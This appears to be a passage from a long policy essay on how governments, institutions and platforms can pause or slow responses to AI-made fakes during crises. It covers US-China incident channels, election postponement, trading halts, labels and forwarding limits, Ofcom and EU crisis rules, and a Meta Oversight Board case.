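The United States and China agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998 and a defence link in 2008, and added video to the defence link in 2015, according to an article in War on the Rocks. But it has been difficult to get someone to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The US military magazine The Watch cites a Politico report that later talks between the two armed forces still hadn't produced a reliable crisis link.

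On 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a new channel for incidents involving AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Days earlier, a group of American and Chinese security experts had called for something similar. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their warning that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The experts also proposed human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

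The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

It is therefore uncertain whether a fake would qualify. If a private person uses a Chinese model to make a video of an American admiral ordering an attack, China may not even know that its model was involved. A better trigger would be any recording that seems to show either side's leaders or commanders ordering force, whoever made it. The channel's value would also depend on the expertise of the people answering it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations on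 the site Logogram, lists expertise as a gap in existing links, along with speed, protocols and resilience. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' regular talks about incidents at sea, since the habit of meeting is easier to build before a crisis.

Voice is a poor choice for such a line because voices are now easy to clone. The Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, has always carried written messages, originally by teleprinter, because its designers believed that leaders might mishear each other or speak rashly.

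### Moving a vote

Laws on postponing elections are mostly narrow. In the United States, Congress fixes the date of federal elections and the president cannot move it. Since 2022 a state may extend voting for president only because of extraordinary and catastrophic events, and only under laws it passed beforehand. In a British general election, if rioters interrupt voting at a polling station, the official in charge must adjourn it until the next day. New York stopped its primary on 11 September 2001 after the attacks began and held it again two weeks later.

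Small extensions of voting hours are much more common. On polling day in 2024, hoax bomb threats briefly emptied several polling places in Fulton County, Georgia, which then stayed open later to make up for the lost time. The FBI said that many of that day's threats came from Russian email domains. Under federal law, people who vote in extra hours ordered by a court at short notice use provisional ballots, which officials keep separate. If a higher court later rejects the extension, officials can exclude those ballots without affecting anyone else's.

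That design would suit a false message about where or when to vote, like the texts that some Fulton County voters received in 2026. Keeping the right place open an hour longer helps the people who went to the wrong one. Longer hours would do nothing about a false accusation against a candidate, because no fixed number of hours would undo its effect. Postponing the whole vote over such an accusation would let a foreign intelligence service delay an American election with one video.

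### How pauses go wrong

#### People rush to act first

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading across the market for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The market was open for less than half an hour in total that day, and regulators dropped the rule on 8 January. Investors who expected a halt had good reason to sell before it began.

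Economists call this the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory group to the SEC cited the Chinese evidence and wanted the first American trigger raised to 10%. The working group on the 2020 halts disagreed. The index fell further after trading reopened on all four days. On three of them its low was between 8% and 10% below the previous close, and on 16 March it was 12.2% below. Prices stopped falling at levels with no obvious link to either trigger, as one would expect without a magnet effect. But four days is not much evidence, and the exchanges were judging their own rule. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Hui Chen and three colleagues modelled the question and found that a halt can lower prices and make it more likely that its trigger is reached.

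The distance between the triggers probably explains part of the difference. The Chinese market closed at two percentage points beyond the first halt, while in the American market even the second short halt was six points beyond the first.

Money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts, are the clearest American example of how a known trigger for a pause can speed up withdrawals. From 2016, some of these funds could block withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors pulled out faster from funds that were close to that threshold. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and blocked withdrawals in 2023. This is a reason for a bank or company not to publish an exact trigger that customers can see approaching.

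#### The pause confirms the rumour

If a bank freezes withdrawals an hour after a fake recording of its chief executive, many customers will take the freeze as proof that the recording is true. The freeze is strong evidence, because sound banks seldom freeze withdrawals. If a customer gives the recording a 20% chance of being true, and a freeze is eight times as likely at a failing bank as at a sound one, then by Bayes' rule the freeze raises that chance to 67%.

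A routine pause reveals less than an unusual one. People don't usually take a five-minute trading halt in one share as proof of anything about the company, because such halts are frequent and automatic. A bank that always delays large online transfers by an hour can check a suspicious one without revealing its suspicion. When a pause has to be visible, the announcement should give the reason, the time it will end and what people can still do, such as withdraw cash for food.

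#### Somebody wants the pause

The fake at Lancaster may have been meant to stop the trains. Hoax bomb threats can disrupt travel in the same way, and attackers can easily repeat them. In October 2024, Indian airlines received hundreds of these threats in about two weeks, and early ones led to diverted flights. The authorities then changed their procedure to assess each threat's credibility before responding, considering factors such as the anonymity of the account that posted it.

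Any pause that a stranger can set off needs a quick first check, like the one Network Rail's staff made on the bridge, and should cover as little as possible. An attacker gains little from closing one polling place for half an hour. The drawback of the Indian change is that a real threat from an anonymous account is now more likely to be ignored.

#### The emergency is real

On the night of 18 April 2020 a gunman in Nova Scotia, Canada, killed 13 people. He was wearing a police uniform and driving a copy of a police car. The police posted warnings on Twitter the next morning but didn't use the emergency alert system, which reaches every phone. An alert needed several people's approval, and the police were still preparing one when officers shot him shortly before noon. By then he had killed nine more people.

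Sending an alert and cancelling one therefore need different rules. After its false missile alert, Hawaii required two people to send an alert, which seems right if a second person is always on duty, but one person should be able to cancel it.

#### Incumbents like it too much

On 3 February 2024 President Macky Sall of Senegal postponed the presidential election due on 25 February, citing a dispute over how judges had vetted the candidates. Parliament then put the vote off until December, after police had removed some opposition members from the chamber. The Constitutional Council overturned the delay on 15 February. Senegal voted on 24 March, and an opposition candidate won in the first round.

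A government that wanted to delay a vote could arrange its own convincing deepfake, which would be a better excuse than a dispute about judges. Whoever benefits from a delay shouldn't be able to order or extend it. A safer rule would let an election commission or court stop the vote for a short, fixed period, after which voting would resume unless a different body renewed the pause.

### Rehearsing and reviewing the plan

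Stock exchanges probably rehearse pauses more than anyone else. They test the halt and restart messages with trading firms every quarter, according to FinanceFeeds' *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part*. In March 2020, they opened a conference call with regulators and the futures markets before each halt, as the index's fall neared 7%, and kept it open until every share had reopened.

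Even so, options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts began, and some futures kept trading for a minute. These were minor faults among more than 9,000 shares and about 900,000 options contracts. They would have been harder to find without a real halt, and the exchanges have since fixed the delay in the options systems.

A rehearsal for the water company in the earlier example could take 90 minutes. Someone not taking part sends the duty manager a suspicious video, makes the usual approver unreachable and has a head teacher ring to ask whether to close the school. An observer writes down when staff paused, whom they told and when they lifted the pause. In about half of the rehearsals, the simulated emergency should turn out to be real, or staff will learn that the answer is always "fake". All the messages need clear labels showing that they are part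 of a rehearsal, because Hawaii's false alert began with a drill whose recorded script included the words "This is not a drill".

Links between governments need regular testing too. Operators on the Washington–Moscow line have traditionally exchanged a test message every hour, often a passage of literature. A missing message alerts them to a fault before anyone needs the line.

After each real pause, the institution should record whether the item was fake, whether the check finished and what the delay cost, so that it can estimate the values in the formula. Suppose the company paused ten times last year and finished checking in time six times. Its best estimate of q is 60%, and with L = 100 and C = 20 it should pause when the probability of a fake is above 25%. But with only ten cases, q could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the threshold between 19% and 43%. Realistic rehearsals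 narrow that range faster than waiting for more fakes.

Near misses need a review as well. Under the 2022 rules, the exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt, and must also review the system after a 5% fall that doesn't cause a halt. Without such reviews, triggers become outdated. In 1988 the exchanges set the first trigger at a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the trigger to 350 points, but in October 1997 the market halted after a 4.5% fall, which the industry didn't think justified stopping. If an institution sets its trigger at 10,000 views of a fake recording, the trigger will likewise become too easy to reach as its audience grows.

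## Slowing the spread on platforms

Nobody can ask several million people to wait for a fact-check. The companies that run social networks and messaging apps can, however, limit how many of them a fake reaches before the truth does. Their tools run from mild to severe:

| Tool | What sets it off | When it can first act on a new fake |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A fact-check, the user's own disclosure or data in the file | At upload if the maker or the file admits to AI; otherwise after a check |
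| Prompt before sharing | Any attempt to share, or a flag on the post | At once if it covers every post |
| Forwarding limit | The number of chats, or of earlier forwards | At once |
| Reduced recommendation | Fast growth, or a fact-check | Minutes for fast growth; often days for a fact-check |
| Loss of income | A breach of the payment rules | After the post has spread |
| Removal | A breach of the content rules | Seconds for an exact copy of a known file; hours or more for a new one |

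A tool that needs a finding can't act until the verification delay, V, is over. Prompts, forwarding limits and brakes on fast-growing posts don't need a finding, so they are the most likely to work within a crisis window of a few hours.

### Labels and prompts

In a 2024 paper, Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans. Fact-checkers' warnings cut belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. The warnings also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. The experiments were surveys that used headlines somebody had already checked.

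A label that says only that AI made something is weaker than a "false" label. When Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested both on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, the AI label had about a third of the effect, and it lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. AI labels also do nothing about recycled footage. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw warnings on some false headlines became slightly more inclined to believe the false ones without warnings. This matters in the first hours of a crisis, when most fakes have no warning.

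Prompts interrupt users just before they share something. In 2021 TikTok tested a banner on videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but couldn't verify, with a second warning if the viewer tried to share, and sharing fell by 24%. This kind of warning suits a crisis better than a "false" label because the platform only has to state that the video is unconfirmed, though someone still has to review it first.

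A more general prompt asks people to think about accuracy. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments with about 27,000 participants and found that such prompts cut willingness to share false headlines by 10%. Their team also sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users, asking each to judge the accuracy of one headline, and the quality of the news sources those users shared improved a little over the next day. But these prompts help only people who can tell true from false when they stop to think, and viewers can't do that reliably with a good AI video.

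Before the 2020 US election, Twitter prompted all users to add a comment when they reposted something. Plain retweets fell by 23% and posts with a comment rose by 26%, and Twitter put the overall drop in sharing at 20%. Daniel Ershov and Juan Morales later found that the change reduced sharing of left-leaning news outlets more than right-leaning ones. So a measure that treats every post alike can still have uneven effects, because some users ignore it.

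Small reductions in sharing compound when a fake passes from person to person. If each sharer brings in three more and each round takes 20 minutes, the sixth round, two hours after the start, adds 729 sharers. If a prompt cuts sharing by 10%, each sharer brings in 2.7 others and the sixth round adds only 387. With TikTok's 24% cut, it adds 140. But many fakes reach most of their audience through one large account, as the Pentagon image did through Walter Bloomberg. Only one round matters then, so a 10% cut in sharing reduces the spread by about 10%.

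### Forwarding and recommendation

In 2018 mobs in India killed more than two dozen people after rumours about child kidnappers, many of which had spread on WhatsApp. The company then limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at once, and extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. It said that forwarding fell by about a quarter. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages already at least five forwards from their author. The number of such messages fell by 70%, according to the company's own before-and-after count. WhatsApp can apply the limit without reading messages, because each encrypted message carries a forward counter.

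Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated the earlier limits using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed messages considerably but didn't stop the most contagious ones. In a crisis, a delay may be enough, because it could give police time to reach a village before a rumour does.

On networks with a feed, the platform can recommend a post less often. In a 2017 email that leaked to the press, a Facebook manager wrote that a "false" rating reduced a post's future views by 80%, but that this typically took more than three days.

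Around the 2020 election, Facebook also changed its recommendations for everyone, without waiting for verdicts. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that these emergency changes cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources by at least 24%. The company later reversed the changes. The estimate relies only on before-and-after data from a period when the news was changing quickly.

In a randomised trial of about 23,000 Facebook users during the same months, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less news from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news of every kind and knew less about current events afterwards. Their political opinions didn't measurably change.

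Many researchers have proposed a circuit breaker for content, which would stop recommending any fast-growing post until someone has reviewed it. No platform seems to have published a field trial. The closest evidence is a simulation by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, based on millions of tweets about false claims in the 2020 election. They modeled circuit breakers, prompts, removals and bans. None did much alone at a realistic strength, but combining moderate versions of all four cut engagement with the false claims by about half.

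The circuit breaker's weakness is the backlog of posts awaiting review. If 200 posts an hour spread fast enough to trigger it and staff can check only 50, 600 will be waiting after four hours. In a real emergency, most of them will probably be genuine. It would be better to slow each post for a fixed time, perhaps two hours, and release it automatically unless a check has found a problem.

### Money and removal

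On 3 March 2026, four days into the war with Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of advertising income for 90 days. After a second offence, they would lose it permanently. X would find offenders through Community Notes, or through traces that AI tools leave in a file.

The rule can't stop a fake already in circulation, since a note usually takes about half a day to appear and the penalty comes even later. If it works, it does so by discouraging future fakes. Based on ISD's view counts, each account in two networks that posted war propaganda could have earned at most about $330 in a month, so a 90-day suspension would cost each one up to about $1,000. That might deter someone who posts for the money, but not a government. The rule also doesn't cover recycled footage, which earns just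 as much. There seems to be no published count of suspensions, and no experiment on how much losing income reduces the number of fakes.

Removal is the most severe tool, and platforms can do it quickly once they have a copy of the file. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 got onto the site before Facebook removed them. Users had edited many copies to get past the matching software. Removing a new fake is slower because there is no known copy to match, so a person has to decide that it breaks a rule.

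Removing accounts may do more to slow the spread. Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that links to misinformation sites then became less common, even among users who had only followed the suspended accounts. The attack itself may also have changed people's behaviour.

### Britain's crisis protocol

Ofcom published its final decision on crisis response measures on 9 June 2026. The measures form part of its Online Safety Act codes of practice, which companies may depart from if they meet their legal duties in another way. The measures still had to go through Parliament when Antoniou (2026) described them in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*.

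A threat to public safety counts as a crisis only if it is highly likely to have caused, or been caused by, a significant increase in illegal content or content harmful to children. A local emergency can count, and so can an event abroad that endangers people in Britain.

Each company writes down in advance the signs it will watch for, such as police information, news reports or a jump in complaints. If it decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it forms a temporary team that includes people senior enough to make decisions. Large services also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them. The company reviews its response when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever is sooner.

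The recommendation to have a protocol applies to services of any size with a high risk of terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, or foreign interference, and to large services with a medium risk of any of these. A parallel measure covers abuse, hate and violent content that children might see.

The protocol does not cover legal falsehoods. Several groups asked Ofcom to include misinformation, pandemics and natural disasters, but it replied that the Online Safety Act doesn't give it that power. Ofcom also left out fraud because it sees fraud as a constant problem that needs routine measures. The protocol could therefore cover a deepfake planted by a foreign state and the calls for violence that followed the Southport killings. It probably would not cover the false name that sent the first crowd towards a mosque, unless the name came with something illegal. It would not cover the Lancaster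 bridge photograph either.

The protocol also sets no fixed deadline. Companies should act "as soon as reasonably practicable", while Taiwan gives its ministries an hour or two. The suggested actions, which are only illustrative, are meant to find illegal content faster. They include extra moderators, updated guidance and searches for illegal posts, but nothing that slows sharing or changes recommendations.

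### The European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act has a wider definition, which does not require illegal content. Under Article 36, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives wars, terrorism, earthquakes, hurricanes and pandemics as examples.

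The European Commission can use the mechanism only if the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, recommends it. The Commission may then require the largest platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million users in the EU, to assess whether they are adding to the threat, take steps against it and report on the results. The platform chooses the steps, but it must weigh how serious and urgent the threat is against users' fundamental rights, according to Hannes Snellman. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. There is no public sign that the Commission has ever issued one.

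Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols that platforms would help write and test beforehand. According to the text Prighter reproduces, the protocols apply only in extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health.

The EU has also tried to respond faster. In October 2023, less than two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023) set out how member states should coordinate their responses to such incidents before the Digital Services Act fully applied. In November 2025 the European Commission was preparing a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" for authorities facing large-scale or cross-border manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The protocol was part of the Democracy Shield, a package that Jahangir (2025) criticised in *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination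 With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* for relying on voluntary measures.

No finished protocol seems to be public as of early December 2026. In its *Annual Work Plan*, which runs to the end of 2026, the European Board for Digital Services offers national regulators help setting up their own incident protocols. In June 2026 a European Parliament committee asked for binding tools (European Parliament, *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield*, 2026). The most recent step came on 10 November, when the Commission opened a consultation on new election guidelines for platforms, which would cover safer recommender systems and protection for candidates (European Commission, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*).

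### An unlabelled video of Haifa

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* shows how Meta activated its crisis protocol on time and still missed a viral fake. The Board is a panel of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran. Meta's crisis protocol already covers Israel, and Meta extends it to Iran |
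| 15 June | A Facebook page with 161,000 followers, posing as a news outlet, posts an AI-made video of ruined buildings as live footage from Haifa. Software sends it to fact-checkers the same day, but they never review it |
| After posting | Six users report it nine times. Meta's systems never pass it to a human reviewer |
| 24 June | Israel and Iran agree a ceasefire |
| 18 November | The Board takes up a user's appeal. Meta's policy staff look at the video for the first time and decide that it is too late for a label |
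| 10 March 2026 | The Board rules that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label |
| 8 May | Meta answers the Board's recommendations |

The post received more than 700,000 views. The war lasted 12 days, and the first human review came about five months after the post appeared.

Agence France-Presse had already debunked a very similar TikTok video, and commenters under the post were saying that AI had made it. But Meta could automatically add its ordinary AI label only to still images. Videos got that label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI, which someone trying to deceive viewers won't do. Only in-house staff could apply the stronger label, and nobody had sent them the post. Meta also copies a fact-checker's verdict to identical or nearly identical posts, but the text laid over this video may have prevented a match.

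*AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) reports that Meta left the video up because it removes falsehoods only if they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The Board agreed that removal would have been wrong, but objected that Meta had relied on outside partners to warn it and hadn't assessed the danger itself. After the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three of them for breaking its rules, which took down the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money through Facebook.

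A label might not have done much to slow the spread, because labels on Facebook don't reduce a post's reach. Their only check on sharing is a pop-up that users may see when they try to reshare. Some members of the Oversight Board therefore wanted labelled posts to be recommended less, at least during wars. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the whole Board criticises the dependence on self-disclosure and rare staff reviews.

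WITNESS pointed out that Meta is free to reject the Board's recommendations on policy. There were seven, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* gives its response to each:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Look for dangerous falsehoods in a crisis without waiting for outside partners | Already does this |
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-made content | Declined |
| Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI | Assessing whether it is feasible |
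| Show provenance records to users wherever they exist | Partly |
| Invest in better detection | Partly |
| Mark everything Meta's own AI tools produce | Partly |
| Use the high-risk labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |

The first answer is the hardest to reconcile with the case. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair Mansour reports Meta's defence that it prepares lists of harmful claims before critical events. That helps only with crises and claims it can foresee. The last answer bears most directly on the Haifa video. Mansour notes that a few older recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

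Meta's reporting system failed in much the same way again. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake in which a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rape by refugees. She reported it, but no human reviewed it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, published in September 2026, ordered the deepfake removed as hate speech. Most Board members also wanted new measures to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, while a minority thought political speech deserved more protection.

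### Objections and replies

Civil-society groups criticized the EU's crisis mechanism before it became law. Access Now warned in *Don’t Threaten Rights With Last-minute “Crisis Response Mechanism” In DSA* that it would allow far-reaching restrictions on expression, and free-speech groups complained in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *EU*, that it had emerged from closed-door negotiations. The mechanism's definition of a crisis is so loose that almost any war or epidemic could meet it.

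ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) called on the Commission to clarify whether a crisis under the Act amounts to a "state of emergency" in human rights law. Governments may suspend some rights, including free expression, during one, so without an answer platforms can't tell whether the usual limits on censorship still apply.

Britain lets companies decide when a crisis exists instead of giving a minister that power, though they should take into account any formal notice that follows from a ministerial direction about a threat to the public. But a company may be reluctant to recognise a crisis if doing so would cost it money.

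Time limits are the usual response to concerns about emergency powers. Both regimes set a limit of roughly three months, which is long compared with crisis windows of hours or days. A measure that slows everybody's sharing could instead lapse after 72 hours unless the platform publishes its reasons for renewing it.

The objection about lost evidence is stronger, because evidence has already been lost. In 2020 Human Rights Watch found that 619 of the 5,396 online items its reports had cited as evidence of abuses, or 11%, had disappeared. A crisis can make this worse. After 7 October 2023 Meta's software began removing posts at a lower confidence threshold than usual, and it took down a genuine video of dead and injured people near al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen but stopped recommending it to others, and the Oversight Board criticised that too. Witnesses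 are often strangers with few followers, so recommendations may be the only way anybody finds their footage.

ISD proposed a rapid channel through which civil-society groups could report mistaken removals directly to platforms. Platforms could also keep a sealed copy of whatever they remove in a war, so investigators can request it later. Neither measure restores a genuine warning in time to help people, which is a reason to use reversible tools first.

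Governments have used emergencies to target critics as well as people who spread lies. In March 2020 Hungary made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that could hinder its response to the pandemic. Such a law lets the state decide what counts as false. Platforms can limit the damage by publishing every official request they receive during a crisis and how they responded. One Board recommendation would also require Meta to disclose an emergency step of its own. It would let people share certain information from banned organisations during a conflict, and Meta would have to announce whenever it used that option. In June 2026 Meta was still assessing the recommendation.

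The bluntest official response is to cut off the internet, but this also blocks corrections, so C, the time a correction needs to reach people, lasts as long as the shutdown. The Oversight Board describes how blackouts during the 2025 war left people short of information, and deceptive AI media quickly filled the gap. After the Easter bombings of 2019, Sri Lanka blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and other services for more than a week, but many people got round the block with software that disguised their location. Rumours could still spread among them, while official corrections reached fewer people. Jan Rydzak's study of Indian shutdowns found that protests during them tended to shift from peaceful to violent, possibly because violence needs less coordination. The study can't rule out that officials cut the internet where they already expected trouble.

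#### Slowing everything equally

A forwarding limit or a universal prompt doesn't require anyone to judge what is true, so it is much harder for a government to use against an opponent. Either measure slows the correction as much as the fake, but it also shrinks the head start that the fake usually has.

In the earlier example, each sharer brought in three more every 20 minutes. If the correction appears after two hours, the fake is gaining 729 new sharers a round by the time the correction gets its first. If a limit means each sharer brings in two more instead of three, the fake is gaining only 64. Both then grow at the same rate, so the fake keeps gaining 64 times as many sharers as the correction each round, instead of 729 times as many.

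Slowing all messages equally favours whichever comes second, so it helps the liar when genuine footage of a massacre appears first and a false denial follows. It also delays true warnings, and the Facebook users in Guess's study learned less about the news. A platform could exempt emergency services, but exempting the whole government would give officials an advantage over everyone who disputes their account. A narrow exemption for alerts about immediate danger is better, and phones can receive those alerts outside social media anyway.

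### What a good review would contain

Ofcom suggests that companies log their decisions with times and reasons, and review whether their warning signs worked soon enough. They don't have to publish the review or submit it unless asked. Moderation errors are likely to rise during a crisis, and Antoniou notes that Ofcom accepts this. However, outsiders may never learn how many errors there were.

A useful review would start with the most viral fakes and list when each was first posted, first reported, first looked at by a person and first acted on, with the number of views at each point. For the Haifa video, it would show that the post was reported to fact-checkers on the first day, that no person looked at it for five months and that it was not labeled. The review would have to count posts that nobody looked at, just as an institution's own log has to count unsettled cases.

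It would also count genuine posts that were slowed by mistake. Suppose a platform slowed 10,000 posts, and independent reviewers found that 60 of a random 400 were genuine. That is 15%, so the platform probably slowed between 1,150 and 1,850 genuine posts. The reviewers should also sample posts the platform didn't slow, since otherwise a company could score well by doing nothing.

To test whether a prompt reduced sharing, the platform could turn it off for a random 5% of users and compare how often they and everyone else shared the same posts. The effect on views would be harder to measure this way, because the 5% would also see less of the fake if their friends shared it less. A platform that planned this test before the crisis would have its answer within days, and it wouldn't have to withhold a warning about a fake that somebody had already exposed.
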